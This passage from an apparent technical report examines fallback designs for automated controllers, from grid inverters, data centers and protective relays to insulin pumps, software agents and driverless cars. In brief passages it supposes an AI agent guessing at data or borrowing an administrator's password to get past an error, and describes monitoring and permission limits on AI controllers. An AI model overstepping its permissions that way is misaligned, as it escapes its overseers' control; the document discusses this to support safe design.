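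A null action can be safe for each controller's own equipment and still cause trouble when thousands of controllers take it together. The best-documented cases are in power grids and involve ordinary protective settings rather than AI.

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. When it detects an abnormal voltage or frequency, it can protect itself by ceasing to feed current into the grid. The owner loses a few minutes of sales. But a grid has to balance generation and consumption continuously, and its frequency, normally 60 Hz in North America, falls when generation disappears.

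On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in Southern California spread toward a corridor of high-voltage lines and caused 15 short circuits, or faults, in a day. At 11:45 a.m., the protection system correctly cleared one of these faults in about 40 milliseconds. The fault did not cut off any solar plant, but plants across a wide area together reduced their output by 1,178 megawatts. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops and enforces reliability standards for the grid, describes the event in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

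NERC traced the loss to several settings:

- Inverters supplying about 700 megawatts shut down because they measured a frequency of 57 Hz or less. The fault had distorted the voltage waveform, and the inverters misread it. The real frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. The inverters were set to trip within 10 milliseconds, too fast to tell the distortion from a real drop, and then to stay off for at least five minutes.
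- About 450 megawatts came from inverters that stopped injecting current because the voltage had left the range of 90 to 110 percent of normal. They stayed connected and resumed by themselves, but took about two minutes to return to full output.
- A further 100 megawatts or so tripped on excess direct current, for reasons the manufacturers were still investigating.

The largest of these losses occurred partly because many manufacturers mistakenly believed that a NERC standard, which listed an instantaneous trip at 57 Hz, required their inverters to trip at that frequency. NERC recommended a review to clarify that equipment outside the frequency curves may trip if it needs protection but does not have to. The inverter manufacturers recommended a short delay before frequency trips. NERC also recommended that inverters that pause when the voltage is abnormal begin restoring output within five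 seconds.

NERC lists eleven similar losses between August 2016 and May 2017, four of them on the day of the fire. An alert to the industry followed the report, according to ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW*, but the problem continued. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) covers another loss during the Canyon 2 Fire in October 2017, and its *April and May 2018 Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbances Report* covers two more. In the 2018 cases, too, the grid's protection had cleared the original fault normally. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and other eastern states, approved voluntary guidelines in 2019 for keeping such generators connected.

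Data centers have since produced the opposite problem, a sudden loss of consumption. When the grid voltage dips, a data center can transfer its servers to batteries or diesel generators. The servers keep running, so the fallback succeeds for the owner, but losing such a large load raises the grid's frequency and voltage.

NERC's *Incident Review* (2025) describes the loss of about 1,500 megawatts of data-center load on 10 July 2024. PJM places the loss in the area of Dominion, a Virginia utility. A lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to put the line back into service, but the fault remained each time, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. The longest dip lasted 66 milliseconds.

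Many of the data centers had a control scheme that counts voltage dips. A typical version transfers the load to backup power after three dips in a minute and leaves it there until somebody reconnects it by hand. NERC staff call this a "3 strikes you're out" philosophy (NERC, 2025). The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first, and at that moment roughly 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid and stayed off for hours. Utility equipment disconnected none of it. The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, which was harmless, but operators had to switch equipment out of service to bring the voltage down.

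Counting dips is reasonable for a single data center, since repeated dips may mean that worse is coming. The owner also has little reason to notice the effect on everyone else. According to POWER Magazine, the industry took so long to address the grid's difficulties because they do not appear as a problem in a data center's own event log.

On 22 July 2026 the same area lost about 3,800 megawatts of load, the largest event of this kind that PJM has recorded. A mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service, and data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. This fallback raised the voltage enough to trigger the fallback of a second group, which was drawing 1,099 megawatts. Operators restored the balance between generation and load within nine minutes, compared with the 30 that NERC standards allow, and the grid suffered no significant harm.

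Six days before that event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for computational loads by the end of 2026. The standards passed their final industry ballot in October and would apply to loads of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). But PJM doesn't expect the most relevant requirements, which cover the voltage and frequency disturbances a data center must ride through, until 2027.

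The same thing could easily happen to AI controllers, because many sites may run copies of the same model and monitor. Suppose 100 sites draw 15 megawatts each, and each falls back to zero on 1 percent of days. If the sites fall back independently, the grid loses about 15 megawatts of load on a typical day. If a heat wave pushes them all out of their envelope at once, the grid loses 1,500 megawatts on one day in 100 and nothing on the other days. Each site's records would look the same in both cases.

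Designers can reduce this risk by giving sites different delays, lowering power gradually and staggering the return. NERC asks grid operators to agree on ramp rates with large customers because a sudden reconnection can be as disruptive as a sudden loss of load. Batteries already help where the equipment transfers the load back to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, often within milliseconds. Some diesel systems need a person to reconnect them, so a voltage dip lasting a twentieth of a second takes the load off the grid for hours.

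### The null action in AI research

AI researchers have tested inaction on simulated power grids. In Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE started in 2019, an agent has to keep a grid running through changing demand and line outages. It can reroute power by changing how lines connect at substations. The organizers use a "do nothing" agent as a baseline, and in the 2020 competitions an agent that only matched it scored zero.

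The do-nothing agent is stronger than it sounds, because doing nothing in the simulator leaves every connection as it is, and a grid that is coping well usually continues to cope for a while. Many successful competition entries also did nothing most of the time. Deunsol Yoon and colleagues at the Korean institute KAIST, who won one of the 2020 competitions, let their learned agent act only when the load on some line rose above a threshold.

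Doing nothing fails quickly once a power line is overloaded. The line disconnects after a few steps, and its power moves to neighboring lines, which may then overload too. The winning agents in the competitions used the null action in comfortable conditions and the learned policy in dangerous ones. This is almost the reverse of a null fallback, which would remove the learned policy just as conditions became strange. The competitions are good evidence that an agent shouldn't intervene needlessly, but they provide little support for doing nothing in an emergency.

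Research on side effects also uses the null action as a standard for measuring an agent's impact. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues described a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room, because its goal doesn't mention the vase. Listing every object the robot should leave alone is impractical. A more general solution is to penalize the agent for changing the world, which requires a *baseline*, the state against which changes are measured.

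The starting state is a poor baseline because the world changes even without the agent, and an agent penalized for those changes would have a reason to stop other people from making them. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in 2017 to compare the world with one in which nobody had ever switched the AI on. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind found a flaw in this *inaction baseline* the following year. Their example is an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the agent, the vase would have fallen off the end and broken. Once the agent has collected its reward, it can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

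Alexander Turner and colleagues avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing *at that moment*, rather than since the beginning. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalizes an action a in state s by an amount proportional to

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ is how well the agent could still achieve auxiliary goal i afterwards, and ∅ is the null action. If breaking a vase lowers Qᵢ from 10 to 0 for one goal and doesn't change it for the others, the sum is 10. After the agent rescues a vase, putting it back counts as a new impact, so the agent has no reason to do it.

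Krakovna and colleagues later showed that the new baseline also has a gap. If an agent opens a door and walks away, wind may come in and break a vase. Closing the door would prevent this, but the agent is only compared with doing nothing from now on, when the door is already open. Because the baseline doesn't account for the agent's earlier actions, it can't be used to identify which of their effects the agent should undo. In 2020, Turner and colleagues extended their method from tiny grid worlds to SafeLife, a much larger set of simulated puzzles, where it reduced side effects using only one auxiliary goal.

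For a physical controller, the more serious problem is the assumption that ∅ is harmless. If the steering wheel is kept still on a bend, the car leaves the road. Measured against that outcome, steering around the bend has an enormous impact, so the penalty discourages the action that keeps everyone safe. A car that stops can also endanger the traffic behind it. The baseline makes sense where the world stays safe without the agent, and a null action is a safe fallback under the same condition.

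### A software agent halfway through a task

Doing nothing isn't always safe for a software agent. The program won't fall over or overheat when it stops issuing commands, but its earlier actions keep having effects.

A null action can be unsafe partway through a task because it can preserve an intermediate state that nobody intended. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer accounts from an old database to a new one. It copies each account, checks the copy and deletes the original. After 6,000 accounts it meets a record format it has never seen, and its monitor stops it. Now 6,000 customers exist only in the new database and 4,000 only in the old one. The billing program still reads the old database, so it sends no invoices to the 6,000 customers who were moved. Every program worked before the agent started, and all of them would have worked again if the agent had finished and someone had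 redirected the billing program to the new database.

A stopped agent can also leave things running. It may have rented servers that cost money by the hour, scheduled a job for midnight, or locked a file that other programs need. For software, taking no further action therefore means holding everything the agent has started, while zero would mean shutting those things down.

Database engineers have long solved part of this problem by grouping changes into a *transaction*, which either takes effect in full or leaves no trace. If a program fails between taking money out of one account and paying it into another, the database restores both balances. An agent can work the same way by copying all 10,000 accounts, leaving the originals in place, and switching the billing program to the copies in a single step at the end. Stopping at any time before the switch then does no harm beyond wasting some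 storage.

Some steps cannot be undone. An agent can't take back an email the recipient has already read, and a supplier may refuse to cancel an order. For these steps, the designer has to choose in advance whether an interrupted agent should finish the current item, correct it with a further action such as an apology or a refund, or leave it for a person. It also helps to put irreversible steps as late as possible and have the agent record completed steps outside its memory, so that whoever takes over knows where it stopped.

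AI developers have begun to write rules about when an agent must give up. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. It is meant to guide the company's models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026). Models must also accept being shut down. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

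This is the right priority for an agent in unfamiliar conditions. An agent that puts finishing the task above everything else might guess at the strange record format, or borrow an administrator's password to get past an error. But once a task is under way, there is more than one way to fail it. If the agent in the example stopped at account 6,001 and reported the problem, it would obey the rule, but the billing program would still miss 6,000 customers.

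The agent may not be allowed to undo its work. Restoring the accounts means writing to the old database and deleting records from the new one, and a cautious administrator may have given the agent permission only to copy in one direction. An agent that stays within those permissions cannot restore the accounts. Whoever authorizes the task should therefore decide at the same time whether the agent may reverse its changes, and test that it can.

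## Returning to the last approved configuration

Equipment can return to an approved configuration only if it can reach a stored copy without the controller. Power grids and insulin pumps are the best-documented examples. In both, the usual trigger is a lost connection or sensor, not a situation the decision model doesn't cover, and that difference matters when applying their lessons to such situations.

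### Relays and setting groups

A protective relay trips a circuit breaker according to its settings. For a relay that responds to excess current, the main settings are the threshold current and the tripping time, the delay before the relay acts. Engineers coordinate the settings of neighboring relays to achieve selectivity, meaning that the relay closest to a fault trips first so that as few customers as possible lose power. According to *Adaptive and Automated Protection Settings for Over-Current Relays in Radial Grid Configuration* (2021), local generation and changes in grid layout make conventional settings unselective.

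Local generation can also stop a relay from tripping at all. Suppose a substation relay trips above 600 A, and a fault at the far end of the line draws 800 A through it. Solar plants later connect along the line and supply part of the fault current. If only 550 A now comes from the substation, the relay doesn't trip.

*Adaptive protection* changes relay settings as the grid changes. A relay can store several complete sets of settings, called *setting groups*, and use one at a time. Engineers may prepare the groups in advance. *Validation of adaptive protection framework in virtualized centralized protection architectures* (2026) describes a system that sorts more than 1,200 scenarios of local generation and demand into clusters and calculates the best settings for them. Alternatively, a control center, possibly using an AI controller, can calculate new settings during operation and send them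 to the relays.

### Writing new settings without losing the old ones

Mederer, Lorz and Jaeger (2026), in *Field-ready implementation of fail-safe adaptive protection relay schemes*, tested how to send such settings safely. They connected four real relays to a simulated 10-kilovolt German grid. A remote terminal unit (RTU), a small substation computer, passed the settings from the control center to the relays.

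Each relay needs at least three setting groups: one for normal operation, one that receives the next update, and one that holds conventional settings as a fallback. With only two groups, every update would overwrite either the settings in force or the fallback. An update works as follows:

1. The control center publishes one file with the new settings for all the relays, and the RTU checks that the file specifies a setting group and a list of devices.
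2. The RTU looks up which group each relay is using and continues only if the file targets a different one.
3. It writes the settings, and the relay confirms or rejects each of them.
4. Once a relay has accepted all its settings, the RTU sends a command that commits them. If any write fails, the RTU withholds this command, so the relay never applies half an update.
5. When every relay is ready, the RTU sends all of them the command to switch groups at the same time.

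Steps 3 and 4 work like a database transaction, but step 5 is weaker. A relay that loses its connection during step 5 may stay on the old settings while the others move to the new ones.

The RTU broadcasts a heartbeat signal that changes every 100 ms. Each relay restarts a timer at every change and activates its fallback group if the timer passes 120 ms. It therefore reverts without receiving any message, between 20 and 120 ms after losing contact. A heartbeat just over 20 ms late also triggers the fallback. An earlier laboratory design that Mederer and colleagues cite waited between 1 and 60 seconds.

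The remaining relays still receive the heartbeat, so the RTU has to switch them itself. It tries to contact every relay in 300 ms cycles. If a relay fails to respond in two consecutive cycles, the RTU switches all the others to their fallback groups.

Changing four settings per relay took 1.319 s on average, and changing 100 took 2.863 s, or about 16 ms for each additional setting. Switching between groups took roughly 0.4 s of each total. These times are short enough to follow changes in solar output or grid layout, but much too long to correct a setting once a fault has begun.

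The checks in steps 1 and 2 would not stop a file from overwriting the fallback group by mistake, because that group isn't in use during normal operation. This gap would matter with an AI in the control center, so an AI controller should have no permission to write to where its own fallback is stored. CISA and its partners recommend points where a person can intervene wherever an AI updates control logic, and changes to the fallback are an obvious place for one.

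### Relays on different settings

With the two 300 ms cycles, the reachable relays switched to their fallback groups 626 ms after the unreachable one. During that gap, the relays used settings that nobody had designed to work together.

Suppose two relays protect the same line. The downstream relay, nearer the customers, should trip first, and the upstream relay, at the substation, should trip only if the downstream one fails.

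| Settings | Downstream relay trips after | Upstream relay trips after |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.1 s | 0.4 s |
| Conventional | 0.5 s | 0.8 s |
| Only the downstream relay has reverted | 0.5 s | 0.4 s |
| Only the upstream relay has reverted | 0.1 s | 0.8 s |

Under either complete set of settings, the downstream relay is set to trip 0.3 s before the upstream relay. If only the downstream relay has reverted and a fault beyond it begins in the first 226 ms of the gap, the upstream relay trips first and the whole line loses power, because the upstream relay has its full 0.4 s on the adaptive settings. If the fault begins later, the upstream relay changes groups while it is timing the fault. Mederer and colleagues could not observe how their relays behave then, and they note that the behavior may differ between manufacturers.

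The gap can matter despite being short, because a storm can easily bring down a power line and a communication link together. If faults and lost contact were unrelated, a relay that lost contact once a day on a line with 20 faults a year would have a fault fall within the gap about once in 7,000 years.

Shorter contact cycles reduced the gap, and in some runs the reachable relays switched first. But very short cycles can make the system unstable when message timing varies. Mederer and colleagues suggest that the relays switch at agreed times instead. Prasad (2025) proposes a scheme for checking relay configurations in systems based on setting groups, which could at least reveal a mismatch.

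The experiment supports the method for storing and restoring settings, but only at a small scale. All four relays were in one substation and each protected its own part of the network, so the test did not include two relays in series like those in the example. Mederer and colleagues also could not test relays from several manufacturers, and they assumed the new settings were better than the old ones. If an AI sent harmful settings over a healthy network, the system would install them without any error.

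A separate monitor would have to detect such settings. It could then trigger the existing mechanism by stopping the heartbeat on purpose. Each relay would revert on its own timer, without the RTU having to poll it. Mederer and colleagues did not test this.

### Medical devices that continue at a set level

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives recommendations on fallback modes in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). The document covers devices that measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment automatically, such as a pump that gives more of a drug when blood pressure falls. It isn't binding, and it leaves the specifics of machine learning to discussions between FDA and each manufacturer.

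The guidance defines a fallback mode as the one a device enters when it "stops operating due to detection of a fault". Read literally, this would exclude conditions outside the device's model, such as a patient responding unexpectedly to a drug while every component works. But the section on safety features also includes disturbances in the patient, and FDA recommends that devices detect unsafe conditions in general.

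In the FDA's example, a sensor disconnects while a device is delivering a drug. The device alerts the user and continues the treatment at a predetermined level, without feedback. It also shows how much drug it has given, the history of vital signs, the reason for the change and how to fix the problem. The user should be able to take over safely at any time.

FDA does not specify how to choose the predetermined level, and the choice is difficult. Suppose a doctor starts a blood-pressure drug at 5 micrograms a minute. The patient then begins to bleed internally, and over an hour the controller raises the dose to 12 to keep the pressure steady. If the sensor disconnects and the pump returns to 5, the pressure may collapse. Holding the dose at 12 would be safer for the next few minutes, although no doctor has approved that dose.

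A good controller can therefore hide the change that makes the approved setting unsuitable. FDA warns of a related danger, in which automatic adjustments keep a measurement stable while the patient gets worse, so no alarm sounds and nobody notices. This is a good reason to record the controller's commands as well as the patient's measurements, since the rising dose in the example is the only sign of trouble.

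FDA also recommends that, before automation resumes, the device prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. Otherwise the controller might repeat a dose already in the patient's body.

In the United States, FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) requires pumps that take commands from a separate controller to keep treatment safe when communication is interrupted, lost or re-established. Its example of a suitable measure is returning to a safe, preprogrammed rate. Manufacturers must also show by testing that the pump correctly handles critical events, such as a blocked tube, during the interruption.

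### What automated insulin systems return to

People with type 1 diabetes need a continuous background supply of insulin, the *basal rate*, and larger single doses for meals. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, and an algorithm adjusts the pump. The user often also has a programmed schedule of basal rates, which they normally work out with their care team, and this schedule is the last authorized state.

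ADCES (2026), a US association of diabetes educators, compared what five systems do when the glucose readings stop.

| System | First response | If the readings do not return |
|---|---|---|
| t:slim X2 and Mobi | Programmed rates after 20 minutes | Stays on programmed rates |
| twiist | Programmed rates within 30 minutes, once readings have been missing for more than 15 | Stays on programmed rates |
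| MiniMed 780G | A "safe" basal rate from the algorithm | Programmed rates, unless the user enters a blood glucose value in time |
| Omnipod 5 | A basal rate from the algorithm after 20 minutes | Stays on the algorithm's rate |
| iLet | Continued automation, using blood glucose values that the user enters | No insulin after 72 hours |

Only the first two systems go directly to the programmed rates. The Omnipod 5 instead uses a rate that its algorithm bases on the user's total daily insulin and updates each time the user changes the pump. This rate may well be more current than a schedule that nobody has revised for a year, but it is not an approved setting. If the algorithm has learned the wrong rate, the fallback will be wrong too.

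The iLet has no programmed rates to return to, because the user enters only their weight and the algorithm learns the rest. This spares users the work of maintaining settings, but after 72 hours without sensor data the pump stops delivering insulin until the sensor reconnects. ADCES describes a backup plan as vital, and the pump displays recent daily doses, which can help a user plan injections.

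A controller that returns to approved rates may still limit them. According to *Using Personal Profiles with Control-IQ Technology*, Tandem Diabetes Care's t:slim and Mobi pumps revert to the programmed rate but deliver no more than 3 units an hour. A user whose approved rate is 3.5 units an hour therefore gets less than that. The limit is presumably there because giving too much insulin is more dangerous without glucose readings.

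### Why temporary rates expire

Some insulin systems need no command to return to the programmed rate. OpenAPS, an open-source project whose users build their own automated systems, controls an ordinary pump from a separate computer. Its original algorithm leaves the programmed schedule unchanged and sends temporary basal rates, usually for 30 minutes. When a temporary rate runs out, the pump resumes the schedule. OpenAPS sets each temporary rate so that the user should stay within a safe range if it runs to its end and nothing else happens.

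The calculation is short enough to do by hand. OpenAPS predicts where glucose will end up with

eventual glucose = current glucose − (sensitivity × active insulin)

where sensitivity is how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose. Suppose a user has a glucose level of 160 mg/dL, a target of 110, a sensitivity of 50 and no extra insulin active. They need one more unit. If their scheduled rate is 1 unit an hour and their settings allow the correction, OpenAPS can request 3 units an hour for 30 minutes. The pump then delivers 1.5 units instead of 0.5.

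If the computer fails a moment later, the pump finishes the half hour and resumes 1 unit an hour, and glucose should settle near 110. Without the time limit, eight hours at 3 units an hour would deliver 16 units too many, which could be fatal.

Temporary rates also make repeated commands fairly harmless. If a software bug sends the same temporary rate ten times, the rate stays the same and only lasts slightly longer. Ten single doses would add up, so the original OpenAPS algorithm cannot give single doses. It also limits the temporary rate to three times the highest scheduled rate or four times the current one, whichever is lower, so the user can correct any excess by eating.

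Loop, another open-source system, also sets each temporary rate to last 30 minutes. A pump that loses contact therefore returns to the user's schedule within that time, according to LoopKit, the project behind Loop. The twiist pump runs Loop, which probably explains the pump's 30-minute limit.

The scheduled rate isn't always the safest one. When glucose is low and still falling, OpenAPS stops insulin by sending one temporary rate of zero after another. If contact is lost at that point, the schedule resumes within half an hour, even if glucose is still low. When information is missing or contradictory, OpenAPS returns to the schedule and waits for better readings.

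This idea could also work in the fictional cooling hall. A BACnet command normally stays in force until someone withdraws it, so a crashed AI would leave the water at 21 °C indefinitely. If each command instead expired after ten minutes unless the AI renewed it, the approved settings would return automatically. Expiry wouldn't stop an AI that confidently kept renewing a bad command, so the monitor would also need to be able to block renewals.

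### Cooling plants and recent industrial controllers

Industrial AI controllers usually return to a program rather than fixed numbers. An early example is Google's data-center cooling, which kept its on-site rules as a backup. At first, operators carried out the AI's recommendations by hand. Gamble and Gao report that once the AI controlled the plant directly, the local control system still checked every instruction against its own limits.

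In the later commercial tests, Luo and colleagues used a building management system that Trane's engineers had adapted to switch between its usual rules and the AI. The AI and the rules ran each plant on alternate days for three months, so the plants returned to their approved program dozens of times. This is good evidence that the switching worked, but the handovers were planned and the engineers had tuned the rules beforehand. An emergency return to a neglected set of rules might go less well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* likewise treats the work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

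The building managers had set some limits so tightly that the conventional rules also violated them in the tests. If a monitor had switched to those rules at every violation, they would sometimes have broken the same limit. Engineers should therefore check that the fallback can satisfy the monitor's limits.

Two systems from 2026 use more capable fallbacks. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a learned controller for a local power grid that hands over to a conventional optimizer when it is too uncertain. The optimizer calculates new commands from the grid's current state and the limits of the grid's lines and devices, so it can respond to a situation that a stored configuration wouldn't fit. But it plans only one period ahead, so it may be poor at tasks such as saving a battery's charge for the evening.

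To set the uncertainty threshold, the method runs the learned controller on situations it did not see in training and compares it with a reference controller. It marks a situation s as critical if

ΔC(s) > η_C or ΔR(s) > η_R

Here ΔC is the added long-term cost of broken limits, ΔR is the loss of long-term reward, and the two η values are the tolerated differences. The threshold is based on how badly the controller performed, which is better than measuring unfamiliarity alone, but it still depends on the held-out situations resembling the ones that later cause trouble.

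*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) has the operator choose between the AI and a conventional controller before the AI starts work. The operator tests the trained AI controller under a specified range of stressful conditions and deploys it only if the tests support a statistical safety guarantee. Otherwise the plant stays with PID control, which corrects errors by a fixed formula, or with model predictive control, which plans ahead using an explicit model of the plant. Defaulting to the conventional controller is sensible when a wrong deployment could cause an accident and rejecting the AI only sacrifices some efficiency. But the operator decides only once, so a plant that later leaves the tested conditions still needs a monitor.

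### When the approved configuration no longer fits

All these designs assume that the approved configuration still suits current conditions. A lost connection gives little reason to doubt this. A loose sensor doesn't change how much insulin a patient needs, and a relay's settings fit the grid just as well after a link breaks.

The assumption that the approved configuration is still suitable is much weaker when the decision model no longer applies, because the change that invalidated the model may also have invalidated the approval. For example, an infection can raise a person's need for insulin. The algorithm may then give too little, and the programmed rate, which the care team chose for ordinary days, may give even less. The evidence from relays and pumps shows that equipment can reliably return to an approved state, but it only partly supports doing so when conditions have changed.

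Restoring the last approved configuration is safe only if present conditions are within the range it was approved for and the equipment is still in a state from which the configuration can recover. In the cooling hall, the February settings, which run three chillers, would cool the air by about 0.25 °C a minute at a load of 8 megawatts. At 10 megawatts the air would warm at the same rate, going from 24 °C to the 27 °C limit in 12 minutes. Even at 8 megawatts, the settings could fail if the monitor reacted so late that the air passed 27 °C before the third chiller started.

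The assumption can also become false because the AI works well. Mederer and colleagues argue that their fallback keeps protection at least as good as before, since it uses the conventional settings. This is true at installation, but the grid operator may later connect solar plants that only the adaptive settings can accommodate, and so come to depend on the adaptive system without having decided to. The conventional settings may then no longer detect every fault, as with the 600 A relay.

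A similar problem can arise when the connection between the control center and the RTU returns after an interruption. The system of Mederer and colleagues automatically restores the previous adaptive settings. If the interruption lasted from noon until evening, those settings were meant for midday, when the grid was full of solar power. It would be safer to keep the conventional settings until the control center sends new ones.

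Several approved configurations can cover more conditions than a single one can. Tandem's pumps store up to six profiles, and ADCES suggests additional ones for illness or long sporting events. But only one profile is active at a time, and the pump reverts to that one even if another would fit better. The cooling hall could automatically use one approved setting for loads up to 6 megawatts and another for loads up to 9. That choice should depend on the measured load rather than on the decision model, which may be wrong about the situation.

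### Changing controllers smoothly

A sudden change of command can cause trouble even when the new command is right. If the AI holds a cooling valve 40 percent open and the backup controller immediately opens it to 70 percent, the surge of water might trip a pump. Control engineers avoid this with *bumpless transfer*, in which the new controller starts from the old one's last command. Gamble and Gao list smooth transfer among their safety mechanisms but don't describe how it works.

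The easiest method is a ramp. If the valve may move by only 2 percentage points a minute, it takes 15 minutes to go from 40 to 70 percent.

Another method adjusts the backup controller's memory of past errors. Many conventional controllers calculate their command u as

u = K·e + I

where e is the present error, K is a fixed number and I accumulates past errors. Suppose the air is 1 °C too warm, K is 10 percentage points per degree, and I has stayed at 60 since the controller last ran. Its first command would be 70 percent. If the engineers reset I to 30 at the moment of transfer, the first command is 40, the same as the AI's. I then grows for as long as the air is too warm, and the valve opens gradually.

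Both methods start from the AI's last command, which makes sense for a planned handover. But after an out-of-model condition, that command may be the cause of the problem, and a smooth transfer keeps it partly in force. For medical devices, the FDA recommends that switching between algorithms should not harm the treatment. This is a better aim than smoothness, because a pump that is giving a dangerous dose should stop abruptly.

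The old controller's effects also persist after the handover. Luo and colleagues excluded two hours of data after each handover to keep one controller's effects from distorting the other's results. A monitor similarly needs to wait before it classifies the fallback as failed, provided the plant is still within its safety limits.

Engineers can set a different transfer speed for each command. With only two chillers running, the cooling hall overheats in six minutes. A third takes four minutes to start, so smoothing can delay that start by at most two minutes. The third chiller should start at once, while the water temperature can move from 21 to 17 °C as slowly as the equipment requires.

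## Moving to a minimal-risk state

If no approved configuration fits the current conditions, a controller can give up its task and move the equipment to a state that designers chose beforehand to limit harm. Automated driving has the most detailed rules for doing this. It also has a well-documented case in which a vehicle dragged an injured pedestrian along the road while making a planned safe stop.

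### The minimal risk condition in automated driving

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. A level 4 system needs no such person within its operational design domain, and a level 5 system is not limited to such a domain. A level 4 or 5 system must therefore be able to end a trip safely by itself.

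J3016 calls the result a *minimal risk condition*, a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. In one of its examples, a driverless car in a city center has a failure, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help. A car that stops in its current path can also meet the definition. According to J3016, the right outcome depends on the failure, the operational design domain and the conditions at the time.

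The system may temporarily drive outside its operational design domain on the way to a minimal-risk state. This is hard to avoid, since a car that has already left its domain still has to reach the shoulder. Part of the fallback therefore takes place in conditions where nobody has shown the decision model to work. Designers can reduce the danger by limiting speed and steering during this phase, which J3016 allows.

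J3016 also describes a last resort, the *failure mitigation strategy*, in which a separate function of the vehicle brings it to a controlled stop in its path. This function acts when a catastrophic failure has disabled the driving system, or when the person in a level 3 car ignores a request to take over for too long.

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) sets a standard for the drive to the stopping place, which it calls a *minimal risk maneuver*. It distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the road shoulder and gives detailed requirements for the two simplest types. These are the straight stop, in which the vehicle mainly brakes, and the in-lane stop, in which it also steers to stay within its lane, which matters on a bend. The requirements cover speed, detection, braking, steering and the final position. One test checks that the vehicle carries out the basic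 maneuver, and another checks that a person can take over during it.

According to ISO, the vehicle should stop in the safest achievable way rather than as fast as possible. It may break a traffic rule to do so, for example by stopping in a lane. Once the maneuver has begun, the system cannot return to normal driving automatically. This rule is stricter than the cooling hall's return rules, but it suits a maneuver that ISO reserves for cases where the system can no longer drive.

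The standard doesn't cover how to detect a failure or decide to start the maneuver, because the industry has no agreed way to classify the many possible causes. A car could therefore perform both types of stop perfectly on a test track and still have a monitor that starts them too late.

### UN Regulation No. 185

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185, under which authorities approve vehicles, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. The Global Technical Regulation does not automatically take effect in the United States, because each participating country decides through its own process whether to adopt it, according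 to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). As described during the negotiations, it relies less on tests with fixed pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in service and a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough (UNECE, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

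According to draft guidance from UNECE, the rules on fallback specify when a vehicle has to reach a safe condition, but not how or where. Under the guidance, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and possibly with its hazard lights flashing. Examples include stopping in the lane or on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking spot.

Negotiators found it difficult to say more. In April 2026, UNECE's *Proposal to remove explanation for para. 7.3.1.14 (UNR text)* recommended deleting the explanation of that paragraph. The two classes of vehicle in the regulation might handle fallback differently, and the working group had not fully explored how.

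Braking is one of the few points with a specific numerical value. UNECE's *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) sets a deceleration of 4 m/s² in its fallback entries for the parallel global regulation.

The new rules also rename the goal from "minimal risk" to "mitigated risk". UNECE's *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (2026) was still removing the old term from a table as late as May. The British standards body, BSI, had already moved in this direction. Its *Minimal risk condition* (2020) defined the term in January 2020 as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised", and by June as a stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. "Mitigated" is a weaker word than "minimal", and a more accurate one for a car standing in a live lane with its hazard lights on.

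Manufacturers have to report when a system fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needs to reach. SAE's *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) pointed out in April that the regulation doesn't require a report if the vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place, or if conflicts occur on the way. The regulation also doesn't define an unsafe place. SAE may not have meant its point as a criticism. It was proposing a revision to the wording on such reports, and could have been arguing that they should not go beyond the regulation.

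The final text probably leaves this gap open. UNECE says the June amendments change the fallback requirements and data recording, but mentions no change to the reporting of failed fallbacks. If so, a manufacturer whose fleet often stopped on railroad crossings could record each stop as a success. UNECE says its working group expects at least two more rounds of amendments, and the group could use them to add unsafe stops to the list.

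### Does the definition need a floor?

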